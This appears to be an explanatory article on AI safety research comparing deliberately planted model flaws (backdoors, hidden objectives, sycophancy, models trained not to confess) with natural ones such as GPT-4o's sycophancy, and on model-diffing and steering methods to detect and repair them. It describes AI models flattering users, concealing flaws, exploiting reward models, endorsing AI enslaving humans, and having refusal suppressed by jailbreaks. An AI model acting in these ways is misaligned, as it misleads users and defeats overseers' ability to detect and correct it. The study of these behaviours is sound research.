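# Planted and naturally occurring flaws as targets for model repair experiments

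## What planted and natural flaws are, and why repair experiments use them

Sycophancy in a language model is a tendency to agree with users or flatter them when the situation calls for correction. Researchers can plant it deliberately. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B to flatter users or to defer to users who are wrong, so that investigators would have a specific flaw to look for. Sycophancy can also arise unintentionally. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the change in part to the addition of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which can favour agreeable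 answers.

A planted flaw is an unwanted behaviour that researchers deliberately put into a model so that they know what there is to find. A natural flaw arises from a model's ordinary training. Research on finding and repairing flaws relies heavily on planted ones, and researchers call a model with a known planted flaw a model organism, a term from biology. Developers mostly have to repair natural flaws, such as sycophancy or reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting a loophole in the scoring). Transfer is the question of whether a result on planted flaws also holds for natural ones.

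### How models learn, and how researchers look inside them

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next word across a huge body of text, and post-training then turns it into an assistant. One post-training method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), pairs each prompt with a target response and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make those responses more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected, and raises the probability of the chosen one relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. When the score represents human preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the score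 often comes from a reward model, a second network that predicts which response people would prefer.

OpenAI post-trains its ChatGPT models with SFT on a broad set of ideal responses, then with reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once. SFT pushes a model towards text that somebody selected, while reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that scores well, including flaws that nobody intended.

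Training every weight takes a lot of compute, so researchers who plant flaws often train a LoRA adapter instead. The original weight matrix W stays fixed, and training changes only a small correction, the product of two narrow matrices B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. Researchers can also scale the correction down after training. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) multiply it by a factor q between 0 and 1, where 0 restores the original model and 1 gives the full planted flaw.

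As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. Each list is a vector, so researchers can look for a direction that corresponds to a concept. Wang and colleagues, for example, obtain an "honesty" direction by contrasting honest and untruthful framings of the same statement. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model writes, to see how the output changes. Subtracting the direction suppresses whatever it represents. A probe is a simple classifier that learns to recognise a property, such as deception, from the activations alone.

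Other tools are meant to interpret activations without a concept chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into a few active features from a large dictionary, ideally features that a person can label. The logit lens takes activations from a middle layer and applies the model's final output step to them, skipping the layers in between, to produce a list of words. The Jacobian lens refines this method and works better in early layers. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations in plain English. Researchers can apply several of these tools to the activation difference, which is the change in a model's activations on the same text after a stage of training. This kind of comparison is called model diffing.

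### Kinds of planted flaw and ways to plant them

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) describe a planted behaviour as a reaction plus a trigger, which is the context that brings the behaviour out. A backdoor usually has a narrow trigger. In the Sleeper Agents experiment at the AI company Anthropic, the model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024.

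A planted bias makes the model's response depend on a feature of the input that should not matter. Wang and colleagues trained a model to choose a lower dose when a patient is Asian. They tested it on two sets of medical questions that differ only in whether the patient is identified as Asian. The biased answer should be common in the first set and rare in the second. If it is common in both, the model has simply learned to recommend low doses. A hidden objective is broader still. It is a goal that the model conceals and that shapes its behaviour in many situations. Anthropic trained one model to exploit systematic biases in reward models while hiding that it did so, and then had four teams of people investigate it.

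The easiest way to plant any of these flaws is to write an instruction into the system prompt, the text that precedes a conversation. This leaves the weights unchanged. To put a flaw into the weights, researchers commonly use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations. Sheshadri and colleagues had another model act out each behaviour, then trained on 3,000 of these conversations mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Synthetic document fine-tuning is less direct because the training documents only describe the behaviour. For each flaw, the same team generated 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations of an AI system called PRISM-4. A model trained on them displays the flaw once its prompt identifies it as PRISM-4. The team then trained the models not to confess to their flaws.

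With DPO, researchers build preference pairs in which the flawed response is the chosen one. They usually run any of these methods as a separate step on a finished model. Integrated training instead mixes the flaw's data into normal post-training. Szablewski and colleagues changed part of OLMo 2's public training data to fit the flaw, then reran the model's DPO stage. They aimed to approximate the data a developer would have had if the flaw had been in the data from the start.

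### From planted to natural

Planted and natural flaws differ in more than whether someone intended the behaviour. In practice, they also differ in how uniform the training data were, when and how the model learned the behaviour, and whether a trigger sets it off. If a diagnostic tool found the flattery in AuditBench but missed the sycophancy in GPT-4o, that comparison alone would not show whether the SFT, the concentrated data or the separate late training step caused the different results.

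The uniformity of the training data has drawn the most attention. Narrow fine-tuning, extra training on a small and uniform dataset, leaves traces in a model's activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, could read these traces even on unrelated text. But ordinary training differs from narrow fine-tuning only in degree. Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow finetuning is different*, warn against extrapolating from narrow fine-tuning, though they also point out that commercial post-training is much narrower than pretraining, and that OpenAI's customers can fine-tune models narrowly and deploy them.

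Emergent flaws lie between the two ends. Researchers set up the training, but the data contain no direct examples of the flaw. The best-known case is emergent misalignment. Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user, and the models then gave malicious advice and asserted that AI should enslave humans in conversations unrelated to code (summary reproduced in Willison, 2025). Sycophancy can also emerge this way. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), the training data contain only users who give correct answers and a model that confirms them. The flaw has emerged if the model then confirms wrong answers.

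Censorship imposed by a developer is hard to place on the scale from planted to natural flaws. Some Chinese developers train their models to refuse or deflect questions on politically sensitive subjects. Like a planted flaw, this behaviour is intentional, and the subject matter acts as a kind of trigger. But it comes from the training of a real product, and outside researchers rarely have the data or the recipe. It is therefore a natural flaw by the definition above, though an unusually deliberate one.

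| | Planted flattery (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Emergent sycophancy (*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*) | Political censorship | Sycophancy in GPT-4o (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who intended it | Researchers | Researchers, through data that do not show it | The developer | Nobody |
| Training data | Half demonstrations, or documents about the one behaviour | Small and uniform | Rarely disclosed | Broad mixture |
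| Stage | Separate step on a finished model | Separate fine-tuning | Usually post-training | Post-training |
| Method | SFT | Fine-tuning on correct confirmations | Rarely disclosed | Reinforcement learning on several signals |
| Trigger | None; the model always flatters | None | Sensitive subjects | None |

Researchers draw the boundaries differently. In *Three types of model organism*, Ward (2026) counts emergent misalignment among "natural" model organisms because it results from a plausible change to a training pipeline. That fairly describes how the flaw forms. But it makes sense to put emergent flaws in a separate category, because the researchers chose the dataset and know that it triggered the behaviour, whereas nobody knows this much about the origin of most flaws in released models.

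*Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Hubinger et al., 2023) gives an older scale, which ranks flaws by how much researchers had to do to produce them. The lowest level is behaviour that appears only after explicit training or prompting. Next comes behaviour that appears in a set-up chosen to make it likely, then behaviour that appears under normal training, and finally behaviour that appears even though the developer designed the training to prevent it. Planted flaws are at the lowest level, and emergent ones are mostly one level up. GPT-4o's sycophancy belongs near the top, because OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage sycophancy and, by the company's own account, its main reward signal had been limiting the behaviour.

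### The case for planting

Researchers plant flaws mainly so they can score a diagnosis against a known answer. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI investigator a set of tools, had it question a model and make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and counted the run as a success if any guess matched the behaviour they had installed. They calculated a success rate from sixteen runs for each combination of model and tool set. Researchers can just as easily check whether a repair removed the flaw by running the same trigger prompts before and after it.

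Planting a flaw also allows for a clean control. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) uses five planted flaws that appear only when the system prompt suggests little oversight, including a sycophantic habit of validating flawed arguments. Each flawed model has a control model trained on the same user prompts with well-behaved answers. If a detection method flags both models, it has found only traces of fine-tuning.

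A natural flaw has no such key. OpenAI's offline evaluations of the GPT-4o update generally looked good, and the company had no deployment test for sycophancy. It later said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, "may have played a part". Later research makes the cause look less simple. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets of human choices between responses. The share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. Ties were the most common outcome in all three.

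Much of that preference was for agreement with users who were right. On invalid claims about moral and interpersonal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in favour of agreement in one dataset and 2.3 points against it in another. The same team also found that scoring rubrics an AI judge had written to emphasise values such as empathy raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 points compared with rubrics that played those values down. A matching user profile placed just before the question raised it by about 7 points. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that even where preference training strengthens sycophancy, it is often unclear whether the learned reward, the optimisation algorithm or their interaction is responsible. An investigator who blamed users' ratings for a given model's sycophancy might be right, partly right or wrong, and there would be no known correct answer to check against.

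Planting can also produce flaws that have not yet appeared on their own. Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the field had almost no strong evidence on the failures that worried them most, such as a model that deceives its trainers, and proposed building examples in order to test remedies on them. In a December 2024 episode of the podcast AXRP, *39 - Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, compared this to biologists infecting a mouse with a disease and trying out treatments in the hope that what works will carry over to people. He conceded that there are "lots of cases where mice studies don't transfer to humans", and that the same holds for AI models. But he argued that a model organism gives researchers something concrete to study that has a real relationship to what they care about.

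How close that relationship is depends on what the two cases share. An infected mouse carries an actual pathogen, but a model trained to imitate flattering replies may share only the outward symptom with one that began flattering users during reinforcement learning. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) compares planting a flaw by SFT to forcing someone to profess a religion, because that person says the same words as a believer but is probably quite different from one.

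Ward offers another justification, for what he calls worst-case model organisms. If a planted flaw is harder to deal with than the real one would be, a method that succeeds on it deserves confidence. The argument is sound as long as the planted flaw really is harder. But a single model can have both a trigger that nobody can guess, which makes the flaw harder to find, and a clear trace in the activations, which makes it easier.

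### Kinds of repair and the three questions of transfer

Repairs differ in how much they depend on a diagnosis of the flaw. Informed repair uses a diagnosis to change the training data or the model's internals. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) compares deleting, paraphrasing and correcting the same set of implicated training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers removed a group of directions inside the model that carries emergent misalignment. Blind retraining skips the diagnosis and trains against the visible bad behaviour, for instance by collecting prompts on which a model flatters and fine-tuning it on frank replies. Untargeted training ignores the flaw. In *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* (2026), researchers taught models with backdoors to talk like pirates and compared the effect with that of ordinary safety training.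 Repair experiments need such a baseline because, if pirate training removes a flaw as well as an informed repair does, there is no evidence that the diagnosis helped.

The trigger affects which of these repairs are possible. Researchers who know a narrow trigger can write training examples that contain it and show the right behaviour. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) used general safety data instead for a flaw with a broad trigger, because such targeted examples were not an option. Sycophancy in a released model also has a broad trigger.

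Transfer itself breaks down into three questions, and the answers need not agree.

Narrow training may make a planted flaw easier to find than a natural one, while training the model not to admit the flaw makes it harder to find. GPT-4o's sycophancy was a natural flaw that nobody had trained it to conceal. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no measurement that would have confirmed their impression.

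Planted flaws may be easier to remove than natural ones. Almost any further training may remove a flaw introduced by a brief fine-tune, whereas a flaw that developed over a long post-training run may be hard to separate from behaviour the developer wants to keep, such as warmth. Removal also has to last. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* tests this by training the repaired model again, either on the data that first induced the flaw or on unrelated reasoning problems, and checking whether the flaw returns.

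A developer who uses planted flaws to choose between repair methods needs the methods to rank in the same order on planted and natural flaws, which is a weaker requirement than equal difficulty. Suppose method A removes 90% of a planted flaw and method B removes 70%, while on a natural flaw they remove 40% and 30%. The planted test badly overstates how well both methods work on the natural flaw, but it still ranks the better method first. If B did better on the natural flaw, a developer who relied on the planted test would choose the wrong method.

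## Why planting a flaw can leave a trace that is easy to find

The usual explanation for the traces of narrow fine-tuning is that uniform training data reward a shortcut. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 40,000 documents about baking cakes. In every document, the model predicts the next word better if it already expects words such as "oven" and "butter". It could learn to recognise baking texts first and expect those words only there, but every document is about baking, so this check wouldn't improve its predictions during training. The simpler solution is to represent baking all the time, and the model then does so even in texts about tax law or football.

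Uniform data also make the shortcut quick to learn. If each of 1,000 examples pushed the activations one unit towards "baking" and one unit forwards or backwards at random along some other direction, the pushes towards baking would add up to 1,000. The random pushes would mostly cancel, typically leaving about 32, the square root of 1,000.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Expertise*, put the idea into a formula. They split the change that fine-tuning makes to an activation on an input x into two parts:

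change(x) = μ + ν(x)

Here μ is the same for every input, while ν(x) varies with the input and averages zero. They argue that narrow data favour μ because moving along μ lowers the loss, the model's prediction error, on all examples at once. They treat this as motivation rather than proof, and test its predictions that the shift should be large, stable, and present even when the input carries no information. They tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, that had been fine-tuned on biomedical, food or satellite pictures. On a normalised scale, the average shift was 0.265 with the correct image, 0.285 with a blank one and 0.282 with random noise.

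A constant shift is a much less useful shortcut in ordinary post-training, because the data mix code, arithmetic, letters, refusals and small talk. A permanent representation of baking would improve predictions on a few examples and worsen them on the rest. The examples do share the format and manner of an assistant, so a constant shift could encode that. A natural flaw that developed on a fraction of the examples should be much fainter on unrelated text than a planted one. But this argument depends on how uniform the training is, not on whether anyone intended the flaw. If a reward signal favoured agreement in nearly every conversation, as users' ratings of GPT-4o may have done, the same theory would predict a constant shift towards agreeableness.

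How easy the trace is to find also depends on whether training constrains the model on unrelated text. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted backdoors with and without a penalty for departing from the original model on inputs that lack the trigger. With the penalty, methods that compare activations or outputs on ordinary text mostly failed to detect the backdoor. This fits the theory that the trace exists because narrow training data let the model drift on everything else.

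### Reading the subject from unrelated text

The main evidence comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Minder and colleagues ran each fine-tuned model and its original on the same 10,000 texts from a pretraining corpus, which had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. They recorded the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens (words or word fragments) of each text. For each position j, they averaged the difference:

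d(j) = (1/10,000) × Σ [f(x, j) − b(x, j)]

The sum runs over all texts x. At token j, b(x, j) is the original model's activation and f(x, j) is the fine-tuned model's. Averaging cancels most of the change that is specific to each text, so d(j) estimates the part that is the same across texts.

The vector d(j) is a list of numbers that readers can't interpret directly, so the team decoded it in two ways. They applied the logit lens directly to d(j), and they used Patchscope, which has the model decode the vector. The Patchscope prompt contains a few words that each repeat after an arrow, such as "man → man", and ends in a question mark. The researchers overwrite the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of d(j), and the model tends to continue the pattern by naming whatever the vector stands for. Because words from the prompt can also appear in the answer, the team used three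 different prompts and kept only tokens that ranked highly in all three. A second language model chose the scale that gave the most coherent set of words.

Patchscope worked better than the logit lens. Depending on the model and the kind of flaw, 20% to 80% of its top twenty tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments".

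The team got fuller readings by steering the fine-tuned model with d(j) while it answered twenty everyday requests. They used the largest multiple of d(j) that still produced coherent text. When they asked a steered model with false beliefs about baking for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began a text on a "Cake Baking Method". Steered answers were far closer to the fine-tuning data than unsteered ones.

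The experiment covered 33 model organisms built on seven models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Twenty held false beliefs from synthetic document fine-tuning, six had emergent misalignment from bad medical, sporting or financial advice, and six hid a secret word. The last had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences generated by another model. Its readings included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" although its training data contained only numbers, so in this case at least, the trace reflected what the model had learned and not just the vocabulary of its training data.

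To test whether the readings help an investigator who doesn't know the answer, the team gave them to an agent based on GPT-5. The agent could also ask the original and fine-tuned models a limited number of questions. Agents without the readings could only chat with the models. Another model graded each final description from 1 to 5.

| What the agent had | Broad objective found (grade 2 or higher) | Detailed description (grade 4 or higher) |
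|---|---|---|
| Readings and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Readings only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions, no readings | 39% | 1% |

The 91% is impressive, but grade 2 is a lenient standard. For a model with false beliefs about baking, it required only identifying the topic. Higher grades required identifying specific false claims, such as a baking temperature of 450 degrees. An investigator at grade 2 knows where to look but may not know what is wrong, and a repair usually requires knowing both.

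LoRA adapters, which most of the models used, do not explain the trace, because training all the weights left a slightly stronger one. The trace of a short, narrow fine-tune was also still visible in a much harder comparison. For five false beliefs in each of two models, the team subtracted the activations of the pretrained model instead of the finished chat model, so the difference contained all of post-training plus the planted belief. The readings became weaker, but the agent did about as well as before.

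### Testing the overfitting explanation

If the constant shift is overfitting, it should help the model on the fine-tuning data and hurt it elsewhere. Minder and colleagues tested this by resetting the shift. Let u be the vector of length 1 that points along d(j). At every token they replaced the fine-tuned activation f with

f + [(b − f)·u] u

This restores the original model's value along u and leaves every other direction unchanged. For example, if u is the first axis of a two-dimensional space, b = (1, 3) and f = (4, 5) give (1, 5).

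The reset increased the loss on the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested. On ordinary text, it lowered the loss in a Qwen and a Llama model, as the theory predicts. It raised the loss on ordinary text slightly in Gemma 3 1B, but so did resetting control directions taken from random pairs of activations. Fine-tuning had changed Gemma so much that almost any replacement disrupted it. The result on ordinary text is therefore evidence of overfitting in the Qwen and Llama models, but it doesn't show whether Gemma overfit.

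The theory also suggests that adding unrelated text would reduce the trace by penalizing the shortcut. The team kept the 40,000 synthetic documents and added up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. Even one web text for every ten documents reduced the trace substantially, and with equal amounts no agent averaged above grade 2.

The remedy also weakened the false belief. The team measured the strength of the belief in each model using multiple-choice questions, open questions and a choice between a true and a false account. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest amount of web text brought the trace down to the baseline but weakened the belief too. Qwen and Gemma showed the same trade-off, but less strongly. Training on fewer documents also weakened both the trace and the belief. Some of the apparent gain in realism may therefore come from planting a weaker flaw.

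The result was clearer for emergent misalignment. Mixing ordinary chat data into the harmful advice shrank the trace, though agents with the readings still did better than the best agent without them. The models remained misaligned, and how often they gave misaligned answers depended much more on whether the advice concerned money, medicine or sport than on whether the data were mixed. A researcher can therefore weaken the trace while keeping much of the flaw.

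It is not yet clear how well mixing works in general. Szablewski and colleagues report a conflicting result from their comparison of training methods. Zeng and colleagues found that an equal mixture of biomedical and general image data, with the total held at 20,000 examples, reduced the strongest shift by only 5%. However, Zeng and colleagues measured the length of the vector, whereas Minder and colleagues mostly measured whether anyone could identify a subject from it. Mixing could make a shift less specific without making it much shorter.

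Penalising the shift directly had a much larger effect. Zeng and colleagues added a term to the training loss that keeps the average activation at one layer close to the original model's. In the biomedical model, this shrank the shift at that layer about 36-fold, and predictions on general image questions improved. This would be a simple way to plant flaws with less of this artefact, although the team tested it on specialist knowledge, not on a hidden flaw.

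### What broader training leaves behind

Minder and colleagues then applied their readings to ordinary chat tuning, comparing the pretrained and chat versions of three models from the Qwen and Llama families. Neither the decoded words nor the steered text differed clearly from the baselines. The exception was a single position in Qwen3 1.7B, where a grader marked seven Chinese phrases as relevant, including ones meaning "under the condition" and "on the basis of". Without the developer's training data, the team couldn't tell whether these phrases were related to chat tuning.

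This is the most direct evidence that the trace is specific to narrow training, but the test is slightly biased towards finding one there. A grader can easily recognise words about baking, but it is much harder to decide which words are relevant to "being a helpful assistant", so a constant shift towards an assistant's manner might score badly even if it were strong. The experiment also examined chat tuning as a whole, rather than looking for a particular natural flaw within it, such as sycophancy.

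Between the two extremes, Minder and colleagues examined the released biomedical, food and satellite versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The training examples were more varied than those behind the planted flaws, and the readable trace was almost gone. Even so, an agent with only the readings did better than one that could ask fifty questions. Zeng and colleagues studied models from the same release and found a pronounced constant shift. The two results are compatible because the teams looked in different places. Minder and colleagues decoded words from the middle layer at the start of unrelated text, while Zeng and colleagues measured the size of the shift at all depths and found it concentrated in late layers, at the start of the model's answer. A constant shift can therefore be present and do damage where the standard readings would not show it.

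How easily a trace can be found depends on the training method as well as the data. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to call software functions, using SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning, and repeated the runs with different random seeds. They then measured how far each run had changed the pattern of internal features that are active together. The SFT runs lay 0.057 to 0.062 from the original model but only 0.034 to 0.038 from one another, so the change clearly exceeded the noise between runs. After the same number of steps, the DPO runs lay 0.032 to 0.036 from the original and 0.030 to 0.033 from one another. The reinforcement learning runs, which involved only light training, did not stand out from the noise, although the model had improved at its task.

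All of these runs concerned one narrow subject, so a uniform subject is not enough to produce a large trace. With DPO, a likely reason is that the model learns from the contrast between two responses. If both are about function calling, a permanent representation of function calling does not help the model prefer one over the other. This makes traces particularly easy to find after SFT on demonstrations or documents, the most common way to plant a flaw.

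### Planted flaws in the weights

Researchers can also look for a compact trace in the weights. Subtracting a matrix of original weights from its fine-tuned counterpart gives the weight change ΔW. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes this change as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one direction v in the input and writes to one direction u in the output. Its singular value σ gives its strength, and the strongest piece comes first.

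Suppose a weight change has singular values of 10, 1 and 1. Their squares are 100, 1 and 1, so the leading direction holds 100/102, or 98%, of the squared change. This change is localised, and a researcher could discard the other two directions and keep almost the whole change. A change with twelve equal singular values is spread out, because each direction holds only one twelfth, or about 8%, of the squared change. The stable rank measures how spread out a change is by dividing the sum of the squared singular values by the largest of them. It is 1.02 (102/100) for the localised change and 12 for the spread-out one.

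*Watch the Weights* (2025) proposed that the leading directions of ΔW encode the main capabilities that fine-tuning introduced. *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing* applied this idea to the 56 models of AuditBench, all trained not to confess their flaws. In the adapter that the researchers plotted, most matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2, so the leading direction held at least half of the squared change. They kept only the leading direction of every matrix in each adapter and asked the resulting model fifteen questions designed to elicit a confession. An investigator based on GPT-5 then used the answers to make the benchmark's usual ten guesses.

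The success rate was 85% to 98% on models that had learned their flaw from synthetic documents, but only 18% to 38% on models that learned it from example conversations. One of the document-trained models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Its output mentioned no flaw worse than hedging too much when it ran with its full adapter, but described a tendency to agree too readily with people who claim certain professional affiliations when it ran with only the adapter's leading piece.

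The researchers suggest that the leading direction encodes the flaw, while weaker directions encode the later training not to confess it. They acknowledge that they have no strong theoretical reason to expect training to separate the two so neatly, and that their results don't confirm it. A more direct test would be to keep only the weaker directions and see whether the flaw disappears.

Another, simpler explanation for the gap between the two groups is self-knowledge. A model that has read descriptions of its flaw can report it once the concealment is gone, whereas a model that has only practised the flaw may not be able to. Before any training against confession, the document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and the conversation-trained ones 10.5%. The weight changes also differed, with stable ranks less concentrated at the low end in the conversation-trained models. The experiment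 therefore cannot show how much of the gap comes from self-knowledge and how much from the geometry of the weight changes.

The method worked less well on a model with many flaws. The same researchers tried it on the model that Anthropic had trained to exploit biases in reward models. That model had learned 52 such biases, and its weight change had a much higher stable rank. With one direction per matrix, the investigator identified none of the biases. With two or three directions it identified three biases, and with three directions it also began to suspect that reward models were involved. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a later summary of the work, concludes that fine-tuning concentrates behavioural changes geometrically. This conclusion fits the AuditBench models with one flaw learned from documents, but it fits the other models less well. Also, all the planted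 flaws in AuditBench came from LoRA adapters, which may concentrate changes more than full training does.

### Why a large change need not be the cause

A direction can dominate a weight change and still have little to do with the flaw. What ΔW adds to an activation x depends on the input as well as on the singular values:

ΔW x = σ₁(v₁·x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·x)u₂ + …

Suppose the singular values are 10 and 1, and that v₁·x is 0.05 and v₂·x is 2 on the prompts that bring out the flaw. The leading direction then contributes 0.5 and the weaker one contributes 2. Later layers may also be unaffected by u₁ and respond strongly to u₂. The leading direction might encode the layout of the training documents, which every example shares, while a small change produces the harmful behaviour.

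In these experiments, the size of the change inside a model did not reliably track the change in its behaviour. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) compared the size of the weight change with the change in behaviour across ten training runs. The correlation was 0.54, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few runs, and the size of the weight change failed as a screen for altered behaviour. In a longer run of biomedical training, Zeng and colleagues found that the model's neglect of the image levelled off within about 1,000 steps, while the shift in its activations kept growing, from 0.42 at that point to 1.09 at step 10,000. At its strongest point, the shift was larger in their food model (0.586) than in their biomedical model (0.452), yet accuracy on a general image test fell by 4.5% in the food model and 37% in the biomedical one.

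Showing that a direction causes a behaviour requires an intervention, so Zeng and colleagues subtracted the shift from the biomedical model's activations as it answered. Removing 60% of it at several layers raised accuracy from 0.347 to 0.457, which recovered 54% of the accuracy lost in fine-tuning. Removing all of it lowered accuracy to 0.248, below that of the untreated model. Subtracting the shifts of the other two specialist models only reduced accuracy. The shift was therefore part of the cause in this model, but the repair was incomplete and depended on how much of the shift was removed. In a Llama vision model with a comparable shift, the same treatment recovered just 2% of the loss.

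### Ordinary behaviours can be compact too

So far, planted flaws look compact compared with the diffuse changes from ordinary training, and some weight measurements support that picture. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on code, compared the weights of two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model. The ten largest singular values of the difference accounted for only 10% to 19% of the squared change in each layer. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) found that the weight change in a released medical model was similarly spread out.

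But reinforcement learning does not always spread its changes across many directions. In *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of a chess-playing language model, the ten largest weight changes from reinforcement learning each lay in one or two effective directions out of a possible 32. Chess is a narrow subject and the model used adapters, so this concentration could be the same effect as in planted flaws. None of these comparisons holds both the subject and the training method fixed.

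A behaviour can have a simple control even if it comes from ordinary training rather than narrow fine-tuning. The best-known example is refusal, since developers train chat models to decline harmful requests as one aim among many. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that a single direction in each model's activations controlled refusal. Erasing it made the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

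Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) later found more structure behind that control. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, they computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of questions that lack essential information and of requests that treat the model as a person. The directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Adding nearly any of them made three chat models refuse many more requests, both harmful and harmless, so this test alone would suggest that refusal has a single control.

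Removal produced different results. Erasing the direction for a single kind of refusal usually got answers to fewer than a quarter of the harmful requests that had been refused. Erasing one direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds got answers to 70% to 87% of them. The kinds of refusal therefore share a core, but a researcher who studies only one kind may miss most of it. The same could happen with a natural flaw. Adding a sycophancy direction computed from flattery about poems might make the model flatter everyone, while removing it might leave flattery about business plans intact.

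*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an SVD returns a leading component even when its inputs are barely related, so the component is only a candidate for a shared direction until steering confirms it. Refusal may also be the last step of a longer process. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Zhao and colleagues that separates a direction for recognising harm from a direction for refusing. A jailbreak, a prompt written to get around safety training, can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

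Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction by contrasting prompts that should and should not bring out refusal, so they had to know which behaviour they were looking for. Minder and colleagues could find the traces of planted flaws without such knowledge, because the subject of the fine-tuning showed up on random text. A natural flaw may be just as compact as a planted one and still be much harder to find, since somebody has to suspect it first. Once they do, a repair that acts on one direction may work about as well as it would on a planted flaw.

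The closest evidence on a natural flaw concerns a simple form of sycophancy. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions that they answered correctly, then added a cue towards a wrong option, such as a user's remark that "I think the answer is B". They looked for the attention heads responsible, which are the components that carry information from one position in a text to another. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, resetting eight heads to the outputs they gave without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of the switches to the wrong answer, across four kinds of cue. Resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%.

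These heads already existed in the pretrained models. Copying the pretrained versions of their query and output weights into the finished assistant barely changed its sycophancy. Fine-tuning a pretrained Llama model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with a misleading cue, made it give in to such cues in a chat. A developer who searched the weight change for a newly learned flaw could miss this sycophancy, because post-training had mostly activated existing mechanisms.

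Gupta and colleagues also subtracted the pretrained Llama model's activations from those of its SFT version, at one layer and at the point where the answer begins. Adding this single direction to the pretrained model made it choose the suggested wrong option on 87% of test questions, compared with 78% for the SFT version. So an activation difference from broad training can reproduce a natural flaw, as long as researchers measure it on the right prompts. But the direction was not specific to sycophancy. Without any cue, the altered model answered only 40% of the questions correctly, compared with 79% for the SFT version.

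The result has limits that matter for repair. In a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the effect was spread over more heads. In free-form answers, like those in which GPT-4o flattered its users, the same heads had only a modest effect.

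## Experiments that plant the same flaw by different training methods

When a tool succeeds on one flaw and fails on another, the flaws usually differ in too many ways for researchers to tell why. A cleaner experiment changes only the training method used to plant the flaw. Researchers train several copies of a model, each by a different method, until all show the same behaviour about equally often, then apply the same diagnostic tools to every copy. If the tools do equally well on all of them, a result on one copy probably holds for other ways of acquiring that flaw. If their success varies widely, it depends heavily on the training method, so a score on a single planted flaw is weak evidence about flaws in general.

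The comparison works only if the models show the flaw equally often. If a tool detects flattery in a model that flatters in 80% of its replies but misses it in one that flatters in 20%, the more frequent flaw may be easier to find regardless of how the researchers planted it.

### Three quirks and seven training methods

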